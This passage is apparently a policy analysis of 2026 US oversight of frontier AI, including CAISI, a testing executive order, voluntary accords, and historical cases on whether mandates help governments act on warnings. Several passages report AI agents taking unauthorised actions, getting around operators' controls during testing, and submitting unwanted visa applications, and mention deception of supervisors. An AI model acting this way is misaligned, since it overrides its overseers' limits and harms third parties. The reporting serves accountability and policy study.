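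CAISI has had little money and unstable leadership. América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, a Spanish version of an Associated Press story, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that people attributed the decision partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, left within months, and the head of NIST has also been running CAISI.

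### When testers find a danger

If CAISI discovers that an unreleased model can help an amateur break into hospital computers, it can tell the developer and its own superiors. The developer may then fix the problem, delay the release or go ahead anyway. A tester that cannot give orders can still pressure a company by publishing its findings, because customers and journalists will ask about them.

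In June 2026, the administration told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing The Wall Street Journal, links the instruction to growing concern that models such as Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or build biological weapons. There is a reasonable argument for withholding detailed accounts of a model's weaknesses, since they could guide an attacker, but CAISI could still have published its conclusions.

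Members of both parties objected. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, asked for CAISI's research to be public where possible because it helps companies that build and test models (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He addressed his letter, which his office published on 30 June, to the National Cyber Director and the head of the White House science office, although CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, so he evidently thought the White House could reverse the instruction.

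In August Representative Ro Khanna (2026), a California Democrat, asked the Commerce Department to justify it by 1 September. He also asked why the White House had, according to press reports, forced out both directors, though the Associated Press says Fall resigned. On 8 November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) still described CAISI as having stopped publishing its research.

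Some results have come out through a partner, Scale AI, which sells data and testing services to AI developers. Scale worked with CAISI on a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or harmful purposes. FedScoop reports that Scale tried the questions on about 30 frontier models. Even when a model identified a possible harmful use for a question, it usually answered. No developer has to change its model because of this finding.

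UK AISI can still publish its findings, and in August 2026 it reported that AI agents had taken actions nobody had authorised, which is the kind of behaviour that people who warn about loss of control have in mind. UK AISI is part of the government department responsible for technology, so its findings could easily reach a minister, but no British law required a minister to answer the report or a developer to act on it.

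The report and the Hugging Face break-in may have contributed to ministers' decision in October to add powers over AI companies to their cybersecurity bill. The government gave a clear response only after UK AISI wrote to Prime Minister Burnham in November. Unlike a public report, the letter left one person to decide what to do about it. Burnham acted on it, but no rule required him to.

In October, three American bodies, CAISI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), responded to that summer's incidents by issuing ten voluntary practices for developers whose AI agents get around their operators' controls during training or testing. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* lists steps such as watching for unexpected activity, confirming that agents are contained before they resume work, and notifying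 the government. Developers face no penalty for ignoring the practices, though they might gain some force later if judges or insurers use them to decide whether a company was careless.

### An executive order called off and then signed

Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 persuaded some officials that the government needed a regular way to examine models before release. Kevin Hassett, who directs the National Economic Council, suggested vetting models "just like an FDA drug". According to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026), officials also discussed having the Pentagon test any model that federal, state or local governments used.

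The White House settled on a much milder executive order and invited the heads of five AI companies to watch Trump sign it on 21 May. It called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some guests were already in the air, according to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026). David Sacks, who had recently stepped down as the president's chief adviser on AI, had phoned Trump that morning without telling other officials. He reportedly told Trump the industry feared that a voluntary review would become a licensing system and slow American companies down. Trump said he had postponed the order because he disliked parts of it and did not want to endanger the US lead over China.

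Trump signed the order twelve days later, on 2 June. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, found the text nearly identical to a draft leaked in May. The main difference was that the government could now see a model for up to 30 days instead of 90 (*Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*). Sacks's call may have produced that change, but other people had also objected to the longer period, and it had a practical drawback. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, pointed out that companies had recently released six models in three months. At that rate, the government would be examining about six models at once with a 90-day review and about two with a 30-day review.

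The White House's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) mostly directs agencies to protect government computers, but Section 3 deals with frontier models. Under that section, the director of the NSA, which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own, decides when a model is a "covered frontier model". The director consults the National Cyber Director and others, and bases the decision on a classified test of the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws.

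A developer may ask whether its model is covered. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, and the developer helps officials choose those partners. The public may therefore wait considerably longer than 30 days for the model. The order does not specify what should happen if the review finds something alarming, so the developer could still release the model on schedule.

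The NSA has far more money and technical skill than CAISI, and it can test models against classified information that CAISI may not be able to see. But the NSA also breaks into foreign computer systems, so a model that finds software flaws is valuable to it as well as dangerous. Three days after signing the order, Trump issued a memorandum telling national security agencies to make the best models widely available to their staff. The same officials may have to decide how dangerous a model is and how soon they can use it.

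The order does not mention CAISI, though it requires officials to consult the director of NIST. It also limits the test to cyber abilities, so a model that was poor at hacking but routinely deceived its human supervisors could fall outside the review. The Congressional Research Service observes that Biden's order on AI was more concerned with keeping AI systems aligned with human values.

The last sentence of Section 3 rules out using the section to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security notes that Trump could not lawfully have imposed such a requirement without a statute, so he gave up little by accepting this limit. The limit applies only to the new review. A later section of the order preserves every power that departments already had, and ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used one of those powers against Anthropic's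 models.

### What officials had delivered by December

The order set deadlines of 30 days for most of its tasks and 60 days for the review of frontier models.

| Task | Lead | Due | Public result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clearinghouse to find software flaws and coordinate repairs | Treasury | 2 July | The White House announced it as GOLD EAGLE on 14 July |
| A test and threshold for covered models | NSA | 1 August | None, because both are classified |
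| A voluntary framework for early access to models | Treasury, NSA and CISA | 1 August | Finished on time, according to the White House, but not published |
| Prosecution of hackers who use AI | Justice Department | No date | A task force on AI, announced on 5 November |

Dean Ball had said that agencies carry out the parts of executive orders that have deadlines. These results mostly support him, but they are hard to check. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that a White House official said the framework was complete but would not describe it or say when companies would begin using it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, and officials went through the final version with a larger group of companies on 4 August. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would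 see the details. Even allied governments did not know whether they could qualify as trusted partners.

The White House chose to keep its framework for testing AI models private, although it was not classified. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found it still unpublished on 10 September. On 13 October, Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered.

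The order also provided no new money, and Treasury had not specifically requested any for the clearinghouse in the coming year's budget. GOLD EAGLE depends on companies telling the government about weaknesses in their own systems. Mondaq's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* warned in July that the main legal protections for sharing such information would expire on 30 September unless Congress extended them. A collection of unrepaired flaws is also an attractive target for spies and criminals.

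### Why the Treasury took the lead

Treasury led the government's response to Mythos, an AI model, which is an odd role for a finance ministry. Frazier and Rozenshtein wondered why Treasury would run a clearinghouse for software flaws when CISA or NIST was a more natural choice. Treasury probably took the role because it is responsible for the stability of the financial system, and Mythos looked able to break into banks. Treasury Secretary Bessent's existing mandate for banks was reason enough for him to take the warning seriously, even without a mandate for AI.

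Bessent's standing also helped. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* describes how he took his concerns about the financial sector to Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, who had rarely dealt with AI policy. She was receptive and helped reopen communication with Anthropic. Companies that ran critical infrastructure also trusted Bessent, so Amazon's chief executive spoke to him about Fable 5, although Bessent did not oversee AI testing.

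Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, had at least as good a claim to responsibility for the issue. Congress created his office in 2021 to advise the president on cybersecurity and coordinate federal work on it. In late April his staff held two meetings with companies and trade groups about Mythos. According to Axios, he came to believe that Treasury was too involved, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross had not responded urgently enough. The export order in June made the quarrel worse. Both men's accounts come from unnamed sources, and a White House spokesperson said the two were working closely together.

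The Harris brothers had described how each office they approached sent them to another. In 2026, by contrast, two offices wanted responsibility for the same problem because it resembled work they already did, as Wilson and Downs might have predicted. Executive Order 14409 gave Treasury a leading role and gave Cairncross the right to be consulted, but neither he nor the Treasury secretary could overrule the other. Their dispute was about cyberattacks, and neither had an obvious reason to claim responsibility for loss of control over AI.

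The Treasury's financial responsibilities may also affect which risks get attention first. Its public statements about GOLD EAGLE suggested an early emphasis on financial institutions. That emphasis is sensible if attackers target banks, but a water company with old software and no security staff might need more help than a large bank.

### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026, executives from six technology companies met Trump at the White House and signed a one-page accord. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, lists its commitments. Each company would control and monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the controls work, bring in independent auditors, and have its board oversee this work. The controls are meant to stop models from hacking or entering systems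 without authorization. The accord therefore comes closer to addressing loss of control than the June order did.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and described it as companies policing themselves. It contains no penalty. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers and might try to treat a broken public promise as deception, but a company could argue that the single-page promise was general enough to leave it plenty of freedom.

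Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a coordinating body under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Clayton is a Wall Street lawyer who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term. Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) notes that he has no background in technology. The Force answers to Trump and Wiles and has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and what the government should do about them. Counting from the announcement, the report is due about 1 February 2027.

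According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the Super Intelligence Force's vice chairs are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, a senior Pentagon technology official and the government's head of personnel, and its members include Vice President Vance and Defense Secretary Hegseth. Under its reported charter, the Force is to examine threats to banking, energy, transport, farming, water and other sectors, and to consider whether a law should make AI companies tell the government about security breaches, hacking and attempts to bypass their safeguards. But according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, its recommendations for improving the federal response are supposed to rely on existing authorities.

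The Force met for the first time in mid-October and adopted its charter. RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) reports that the Force also asked the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology to study three kinds of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". The third probably includes loss of control, so a federal body is now assigned to study it. But the council only gives advice, and its members include Sacks, whose phone call stopped the May signing. He is also listed as an outside participant in the Force, so although he may give useful advice on both bodies, they offer less independent scrutiny of his views than two separate groups would.

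The Force had published no report by late November, and none was due. Describing its role in October, Clayton said Americans wanted to know the government was "the cop on the beat", according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). As an example, he cited Anthropic's agents submitting 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August. Clayton said officials had immediately told Anthropic to help the affected organizations and keep it from happening again. A company that wants to stay on good terms with the government will usually comply, but the Force has no power to fine or stop one that refuses. Clayton said the Force was considering mandatory incident reporting, which would probably need a law.

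The Justice Department, unlike the Force, can prosecute people. Its own task force on AI coordinates prosecutions and civil cases, and deals with Clayton on the department's behalf. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, the memorandum behind it focuses on misuse by foreign states, criminal organizations and people engaged in fraud or other unlawful conduct. A prosecutor can charge someone who uses an AI system to steal, but it is much harder to say whom to charge when the system does something nobody intended.

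### The defence of voluntary arrangements

Officials can set up a voluntary scheme quickly. The White House says the framework for early access took 60 days, while none of the bills in Congress to restrict frontier AI had become law by early December. Speed is valuable when new models arrive every few weeks. An agency can also change a voluntary threshold as soon as it learns the threshold is wrong, without asking Congress to amend a statute or defending the change in court.

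Companies may also be more open with people who cannot punish them. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, notes that companies already voluntarily let CAISI test their models. It suggests that, without a new law, companies could agree to share models with major new abilities a few weeks before release, which would give the government time to spot threats and organize a response. It adds that any official power to block releases will eventually become a political weapon, whoever designed it. The administration's treatment of Anthropic makes this worry understandable.

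A voluntary testing scheme could remove almost as many problems as a compulsory one if it made developers more candid. Suppose, for illustration, that developers let a voluntary tester see 90 percent of the serious problems in their models and fix 60 percent of those, which removes 54 percent of the total. Under a compulsory scheme, wary developers might reveal only 60 percent but have to fix 95 percent of those, which removes 57 percent. That small gain would hardly justify compulsion. But if developers voluntarily fixed only 30 percent of the problems they revealed, the voluntary scheme would remove just 27 percent. The argument for relying on cooperation therefore depends on how often companies act on unwelcome findings when nobody can make them. Outsiders could begin to estimate this if CAISI published its results.

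Defenders also appeal to the race with China. Clayton told The Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", and that being first would help the country deal with the other risks. A voluntary review takes companies less time than a licensing system would. But a light system can also be unpredictable, and the five senators who wrote to the administration in August thought this helped China. In their letter, published by Senator Gillibrand's office, they said that customers who cannot tell when they might lose access to an American model have a reason to choose a Chinese one. They pointed out that a Chinese AI company's share price had roughly doubled after Anthropic switched off its models. The incentive they describe is real, but one share price is weak evidence, since investors may have had other reasons to buy.

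### The criticism

Some critics think the arrangements are too weak, while others think they give officials too much power. Just Security called the June order "a sturdy foundation" for reviewing frontier models because the government would gain a way to measure when a model had crossed a dangerous threshold. But it regretted that the review was not binding. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argued in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the review was voluntary in name only. In June, OpenAI had limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and in July Axios reported that the administration had permitted a wide launch.

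Both criticisms can be correct. Officials have much influence over a developer that has seen what export controls did to a competitor, but they have no settled power to deal with one that refuses to cooperate, and no duty to act on a danger that a developer shows them. The Center also worried that officials could favour their friends when choosing trusted partners, for instance by giving one political party early access to a powerful model before an election. It raised this as a possibility and had no evidence that it had happened.

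Some of the secrecy is unnecessary. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, compares the review with older export controls on encryption and computer hardware, where the government published simple thresholds and kept its detailed assessments secret. Officials could do the same for AI by announcing roughly which abilities trigger a review. This would tell companies whether to expect a review without revealing much to attackers.

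No official is clearly responsible for the subject, which has moved between Sacks, Bessent, Cairncross, Lutnick and Clayton in less than a year. Several of the people who understood it best have left the White House or planned to. A new leader can bring fresh energy, and Clayton is senior enough to get other agencies' attention. But with each change, a developer or scientist with a warning has to find out again whom to call, and the new official may not know what the last one promised.

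These bodies are also easy to weaken. The administration removed CAISI's director in four days, deleted a web page about its agreements with companies and stopped its publications, all without a vote in Congress. In November the Associated Press reported that White House officials had asked CAISI's staff to report to them informally. Critics feared that the White House would soften or suppress findings to please the industry. Others thought closer ties to the president might bring the centre more money and attention. Either could happen, depending largely on who was working in the White House.

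Personal access to the president has been just as important. In the week of the cancelled signing, Steve Bannon and more than 60 of Trump's supporters publicly urged him to make testing mandatory. Sacks made one phone call, and the ceremony did not take place, though Trump eventually signed the order. Access can also help a warning, as it did when Amazon's chief executive reached Bessent. But most experts with evidence of a danger don't know anyone in the Cabinet, even though their evidence may be just as good.

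Congress could make at least one of these bodies more stable. On 25 June the House science committee approved a bill from Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, to write CAISI into law and authorize money for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). If enacted, the bill would make it harder for a president to abolish the centre. Congress could also use the law to protect the centre's director and its right to publish. Developers could still refuse to let the centre test their models, unless Congress also passed one of the separate bills that would make testing mandatory.

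## Earlier warnings that test whether mandates matter

Representative Obernolte's bill on CAISI rests on the assumption that a body with a firmer mandate will deal better with the dangers it finds. Four older American warnings provide a rough test of that assumption. Physicists warned in 1939 that Germany might build an atomic bomb, and in the 1990s auditors and legislators warned that computers would misread the year 2000. The government eventually did most of what both groups asked. Investors and analysts told the securities regulator for years that Bernard Madoff was probably running a fraud, and in the summer of 2001 intelligence officers warned that al-Qaeda was about to attack. In those two cases, the offices responsible for preventing the harm failed to do so.

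### The atomic bomb

In December 1938, chemists in Berlin discovered that uranium atoms split when neutrons hit them. Three months later, George Pegram, a physicist at Columbia University, telephoned the Navy Department and arranged for his colleague Enrico Fermi to explain what the discovery might mean. According to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the Navy did no more than express interest and ask for further news.

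In the next attempt, the refugee physicist Leo Szilard helped Albert Einstein write to President Franklin Roosevelt in August 1939, according to *The Manhattan Project*, an official history (Gosling, 2010). Einstein warned that uranium might make "extremely powerful bombs" possible and that Germany was probably supporting the research. Alexander Sachs, an economist and friend of Roosevelt, could not get a meeting to discuss the letter until 11 October. Roosevelt worried at first about finding the money, but Sachs persuaded him in a second conversation over breakfast, and Roosevelt appointed an Advisory Committee on Uranium.

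Lyman Briggs, the committee's chairman, ran the National Bureau of Standards, now called NIST, where CAISI sits. The committee met within ten days and soon recommended buying graphite and uranium oxide for Fermi and Szilard's experiments. The first government money, $6,000, followed in February 1940. Private foundations paid for most American research on the subject that year. The committee had a mandate from the president, but it depended on the armed forces for funds. It also had good reason not to hurry, because Fermi thought in 1939 that there was "little likelihood of an atomic bomb".

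In June 1940, with France about to fall, the science administrator Vannevar Bush needed less than ten minutes to persuade Roosevelt to create a National Defense Research Committee. The new committee had its own money, and it absorbed the Uranium Committee and removed that committee's military members. Bush also barred foreign-born scientists from membership for security reasons, so the refugees who had raised the alarm could do the research but not sit on the committee.

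Work was still slow in early 1941. Ernest Lawrence, who directed the radiation laboratory at Berkeley, campaigned to speed it up, and another physicist told Bush that Briggs was moving too slowly. Bush asked the National Academy of Sciences for a review. Its panel reported in May that a bomb was possible but not before 1945. A second panel endorsed that report in July but could not promise any immediate applications. Both reports disappointed Bush, who wanted to know whether the research would be useful in the coming war.

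On 28 June, between the two reports, Roosevelt created the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) and made Bush its director, who reported directly to him. The new office had no visible effect on the uranium work until its London liaison staff sent a draft report from the MAUD Committee, a British group that had been studying the question since 1940. The committee calculated that about ten kilograms of purified uranium-235 would be enough for an enormous explosion, that existing aircraft could carry the bomb, and that it could be ready in about two years. The Nuclear Museum calls the report the proof that Bush and his deputy James Conant had been waiting for.

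Bush took the findings to Roosevelt on 9 October. Roosevelt told him to find out whether a bomb could be built and at what cost, but not to start production without permission. A third academy panel estimated that a bomb would need between 2 and 100 kilograms of uranium-235, which would cost $50 million to $100 million to separate. Roosevelt approved in January 1942, six weeks after Pearl Harbor. Gosling writes that by that spring the scientists had plenty of money but were short of time.

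In about seven months, Bush had gained an office close to the president, the British had supplied specific evidence, and the country had gone to war. The order of events suggests that evidence was what was missing in July 1941, since Bush already had his office and the American reviews still did not convince him. But his office was much better placed than Briggs's committee to use the evidence when it came, because it had staff in London, scientists who could check the British figures, and a director who could see the president.

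The government's action does not prove that every part of the warning was right. The physicists were right that a bomb was possible, but German scientists were little closer to having one at the end of the war than at the start.

### The year 2000 computer fault

To save memory, programmers had long stored years as two digits, so many computers would read 2000 as 1900. In 1996 Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan commissioned a study of the likely effects and urged President Clinton to put an aide in charge of federal repairs. In February 1997 the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, added the problem to its list of high-risk government programmes (Willemssen, *Year 2000 Computing Challenge*, 2000). On 4 February 1998, less than 23 months before the deadline, Clinton created the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion.

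The council was a coordinating body. According to the GAO, its chairman was to oversee federal agencies' repairs, speak for the government, work with states and local governments, and promote a suitable federal role in the private sector. He could not order companies to repair anything. *Year 2000 Recession?* (Yardeni, 1998), a book by a Wall Street economist, included a section headed "Clinton's New Council Too Weak". The GAO was more hopeful. Its March 1998 testimony, *Year 2000 Computing Crisis*, called the council a "much needed approach" but warned that at the current pace agencies would not fix all their critical systems in time.

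John Koskinen, the chairman, organized more than 20 working groups, each covering one part of the economy. A federal agency led each group, and trade associations took part. Other institutions supplied the legal power he lacked. Congress limited the liability of companies that shared information about the fault in good faith, and the Securities and Exchange Commission took action against brokers who failed to report whether they were ready. The estimated cost of federal repairs rose from $2.3 billion in February 1997 to $8.7 billion in May 1999, according to *Year 2000 Computing Challenge*, testimony given that June. Government and business together spent about $100 billion in the United States.

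Little went wrong on 1 January 2000. A spy satellite worked less well for a time, some Medicare payments were late, and some credit card companies charged customers twice. Nextgov's *President's Y2K council disbands* (2000) reported that the council stayed open to watch for trouble on 29 February, because some computers might not recognize 2000 as a leap year, and then closed at the end of March.

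People have argued ever since about whether the effort was necessary. In USINFO's *What Happened to Y2K?* (2000), Koskinen said the quiet New Year showed that the repairs had worked, not that the danger had been imaginary. A sceptic could reply that countries that started late, many of which spent much less, also had few failures. Experts had also greatly overestimated failures in embedded chips, the small processors inside other equipment. In late 1998 and early 1999 they expected 2 to 3 percent of these chips to fail, but tests at the end of 1999 pointed to 0.001 percent. For a factory with 10,000 such chips, that reduced the expected number of failures from between 200 and 300 to 0.1.

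*Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, includes both of these awkward facts and still concludes that the spending was justified. The senators explained the good results abroad by saying that late starters had learned from earlier repairs, multinational companies had fixed their foreign plants, and many organizations had turned their computers' clocks back. These reasons are plausible, but the senators had spent almost two years urging everyone to prepare, and they conceded that nobody would ever know the full number of failures, because companies had no incentive to report them. Their better argument was that they had judged the risk on what experts knew in 1998 and early 1999, and that the reassuring chip tests came too late to save most of the money.

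The council's contribution is even harder to measure. The GAO's *Y2K Lessons Learned* named leadership, coordination and regular oversight among the main reasons for the government's success, but the GAO had recommended much of this itself. Agencies had also begun to estimate the cost of repairs a year before the council existed.

Koskinen's lack of power over companies mattered less than it would for most dangers. A bank that ignored the fault would have lost track of its own accounts, so it had a strong reason to pay for repairs. By contrast, if an AI company's system breaks into a hospital, most of the harm falls on other people.

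### The Madoff fraud

Unlike the officials in the Harris brothers' story, the SEC was responsible for policing investment firms, could demand their records, and had an enforcement division. Madoff nonetheless ran a Ponzi scheme, which pays earlier investors with money from later ones, until he confessed in December 2008. Senator Christopher Dodd put the loss at $50 billion or more.

In *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (2009), the SEC's inspector general explained to senators how the agency missed Bernard Madoff's Ponzi scheme. His staff searched about 3.7 million emails and questioned 122 people, so the evidence about what went wrong inside the agency is unusually good.

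He found that the SEC had received six substantive complaints since 1992. The most detailed came from Harry Markopolos, an investment analyst, who sent versions of it in 2000, 2001 and 2005. The 2005 version, "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud", gave about 30 reasons for suspicion and called a Ponzi scheme "highly likely". One reason was that Madoff claimed to trade more options than the market could supply. A respected hedge fund manager made a similar point in 2003. In 2004 SEC examiners found emails in which another firm's employees had worked out, step by step, that Madoff must be lying about his options.

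The SEC carried out two investigations and three examinations but never confirmed with an independent third party that Madoff's trades had taken place. It came close several times:

- In 1992 examiners wanted records from the Depository Trust Company (DTC), which keeps track of who owns securities. They got the records from Madoff instead of from DTC.
- In 2004 and 2005 two SEC offices examined Madoff at the same time without knowing about each other, until Madoff told one of them. The first drafted a letter asking another regulator for trading data but never sent it, because the data would take too long to review.
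- The second office asked a financial institution about trades Madoff said had gone through it. The institution replied that there had been no activity in the account, and nobody followed this up.
- In 2006 Madoff gave investigators his DTC account number and expected them to expose him the following Monday. ABA Journal's *Madoff Thought Jig Was Up in 2006, But SEC Didn't Check Trades* describes his astonishment when they did not call.

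Kotz found no bribery and no sign that senior officials had interfered. He blamed inexperienced staff, poor planning and narrow questions. The examiners in 2004 and 2005 concentrated on front-running, or trading ahead of customers' orders. The investigators who received Markopolos's 2005 complaint spent most of their time on whether Madoff should register as an investment adviser. At the same hearing, Dodd said supervisors had told their staff to look only for the kinds of fraud they understood (Senate Banking Committee's *Oversight of the Securities and Exchange Commission's Failure* (2010)). Disbelief played a part too. The Washington Times (2009) reported that Kotz told the senators many people "just didn't believe" Madoff could be running a Ponzi scheme.

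The failure also stopped the warning from moving up to the commissioners, who could have used the agency's full powers. Staff repeatedly received credible allegations from at least 1999 but never recommended that the commissioners act on them, according to the SEC Office of Inspector General's *Program Improvements Needed Within the SEC's Division of Enforcement* (2009).

After the scandal, the SEC said it needed more money. Senator Richard Shelby doubted that money would help an agency that did not know how to use the information it had. He was right that a phone call to DTC would have cost almost nothing, but employing people who know which call to make is expensive. Kotz was considering recommendations on training, on matching staff to the subject of a complaint, and on recording who decided not to act and why.

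Several private firms did better than the SEC, even though they had no legal power to compel Madoff to tell them anything. They looked at the same signs and decided that investing with him was unwise. The SEC's mandate made things worse for other investors, who had doubts but put them aside because the SEC had examined Madoff and found no fraud. Madoff made a point of mentioning those examinations.

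### The summer of 2001

Warnings about al-Qaeda reached the top of the government many times in 2001. Between 20 January and 10 September, the president's daily intelligence briefing carried more than 40 articles related to Osama bin Laden, according to the 9/11 Commission's *The System Was Blinking Red*. In late May Richard Clarke, the White House coordinator for counterterrorism, wrote to the national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, about attacks he expected on Israeli or possibly American targets. He wrote that when they came, "we will wonder what more we could have done to stop them".

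The government did a great deal abroad but very little inside the United States. It closed its embassy in Yemen and moved the Fifth Fleet out of port in Bahrain, and operations in about 20 countries disrupted groups linked to al-Qaeda. In the commission's words, the attacks "fell into the void between the foreign and domestic threats". Agencies responsible for foreign intelligence were watching for attacks on Americans abroad, while domestic agencies were waiting for evidence of terrorists already living in the country. Nobody was looking for foreigners who would enter the United States to attack it.

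On 5 July Clarke met officials from the FBI, the immigration service, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and other domestic agencies. Those who attended recalled being told not to pass on what they had heard. They took this to mean that they could tell their superiors but not send advisories to the field. A White House official, however, remembered asking them to take the information home and "do what you can". The immigration service's representative asked for a summary to share with field offices but never received one.

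It was unclear who should have given these agencies direction. Rice's deputy, Stephen Hadley, said that he and Rice had not thought coordinating domestic agencies was their job, and that they saw Clarke's group as the link to them. A member of Clarke's staff said the group had not told agencies how to respond. Attorney General John Ashcroft assumed that the FBI was doing what was needed. Each had a defensible view of his own job, but these views left no one directing the agencies.

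The split also affected lower-level staff. In January 2000 the CIA tracked Khalid al-Mihdhar, a future hijacker, to Malaysia and learned that he had an American visa. A CIA official who reread the files in May 2001 concluded that "something bad was definitely up", but he was focused on Southeast Asia and did not check whether Mihdhar had gone to the United States. In June a CIA analyst who knew about the visa met with FBI agents but did not mention it. He later said he was not authorized to answer the FBI's questions about CIA information. Mihdhar received a new visa two days after the meeting and flew to New York on 4 July. When the FBI began searching for him in late August, the request to its New York office was labeled "Routine", which allowed 30 days for a reply.

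Unclear responsibility does not fully explain the weak response. The FAA was responsible for the security of American airliners and could order airlines to adopt new procedures, but it did not believe that suicide hijackings were a real danger. It issued a few orders that summer, but none increased security at checkpoints or on board aircraft. It also gave airlines a presentation that raised the possibility of suicide hijackings but added that "fortunately" there was no sign of any group planning one.

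The evidence was also much weaker than the evidence against Madoff. Most of the reports concerned threats overseas, and few gave a time, place or method. The 9/11 Commission could not say for certain whether they were connected to the plot. The FBI's head of counterterrorism wished he had had 500 analysts working on bin Laden threat information instead of two. According to Fox News' summary of the commission's findings, terrorism was not the overriding security concern for either President Clinton or President Bush before the attacks. The commission identified failures of imagination, policy, capabilities and management, and clearer mandates would mainly have helped with the management failures.

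### Comparing the cases

The uranium research needs two rows, because the same president dealt with the same warning through two very different bodies.

| Case | Mandate | Legal authority | Capacity | Political backing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium Committee, 1939–40 | Study uranium and advise | Hardly needed for research | Very little money | The president was interested but in no hurry | Slow research |
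| OSRD, from 1941 | Direct wartime science, including uranium | Hardly needed for research | Leading scientists and, by 1942, ample money | Direct access to the president | A full bomb programme |
| Year 2000 council, 1998–2000 | Coordinate repairs | None over companies | Borrowed from agencies and trade associations | Strong, from both parties | Few failures, for disputed reasons |
| SEC and Madoff, 1992–2008 | Clear | Strong | Too few staff who understood the fraud | No one at the top blocked the work or pushed it | The fraud lasted until he confessed |
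| Domestic agencies, 2001 | Stopped at the line between foreign and domestic threats | Strong in places, as at the FAA | No plan and few analysts | Terrorism was one concern among many | Almost no new protection at home |

The Madoff case shows that a mandate, legal authority and good warnings are not always enough. Wohlstetter's account of Pearl Harbor had already suggested this. The year 2000 council suggests that a body can sometimes do without power over companies, provided the companies have their own reasons to act.

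Political backing fits the results better than anything else in the table, but five rows are too few to rely on. If none of the four conditions made any difference, and a coin toss decided whether each was present in each row, there would still be about a 12 percent chance that at least one of them matched all five results. The cases are also famous because of how they turned out. Official inquiries rarely study an office that received a warning and dealt with it successfully, so studying disasters cannot show how often mandates work.

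### Which comes first, the mandate or the concern

Governments usually create a mandate when they are already worried. If so, offices with mandates will act on more warnings than offices without them, even if the mandates themselves have no effect.

Suppose that leaders receive 100 warnings and take 20 of them seriously. They create or already have a mandate for 15 of those 20, but for only 8 of the other 80. Suppose also that, with or without a mandate, the government acts on 80 percent of the warnings its leaders take seriously and 5 percent of the rest. It will act on about 12 of the 23 warnings covered by a mandate, or 54 percent, and on about 8 of the 77 others, or 10 percent. Someone who compared only those two percentages would conclude that a mandate makes action five times as likely.

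The dates in the successful cases fit this objection well. Roosevelt approved Bush's first committee as France was falling, and he created OSRD six days after Germany invaded the Soviet Union. Clinton set up the year 2000 council after Moynihan and the auditors had pressed for action for many months. In both cases, leaders created a new body in response to a danger that already worried them. In the failed cases, the SEC and the FAA had held their mandates for decades before the warnings arrived. We would expect this pattern if leaders' concern explains most of the difference in outcomes.

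Some evidence suggests that mandates do matter. Roosevelt was persuaded in October 1939, but for months his concern produced only a committee and $6,000. He was probably more worried in 1941, which weakens the comparison, but it still suggests that a president's concern achieves little until it reaches a body with money and staff. The summer of 2001 offers a closer comparison, because the same leaders received the same stream of warnings. Agencies working abroad had experience with such threats and a "playbook" for them, and they acted, while the domestic agencies had no plan and did not. But the threats abroad were also more specific, so the playbook does not fully explain the difference.

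Concern about frontier AI explains why officials issued the export order on Anthropic's models, but they already had the power to do so under a 2018 law. Without that law, officials with the same concern could only have made a request.

A mandate can also be the means by which concern has its effect, which weakens the objection. Roosevelt's worry about Germany led to OSRD, and OSRD organized the research, so OSRD mattered even though the worry came first. The policy question is whether he could have got the same result without OSRD. The slow start under Briggs suggests that he could not have done so quickly.

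Better evidence would come from mandates that changed for reasons unrelated to the danger. When a department reorganizes to save money, for example, a subject may move from one office to another. Researchers could compare how the two offices handled similar warnings before and after the move. They would need many such cases and would have to find the warnings that proved wrong as well as those that proved correct.

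### Where AI differs

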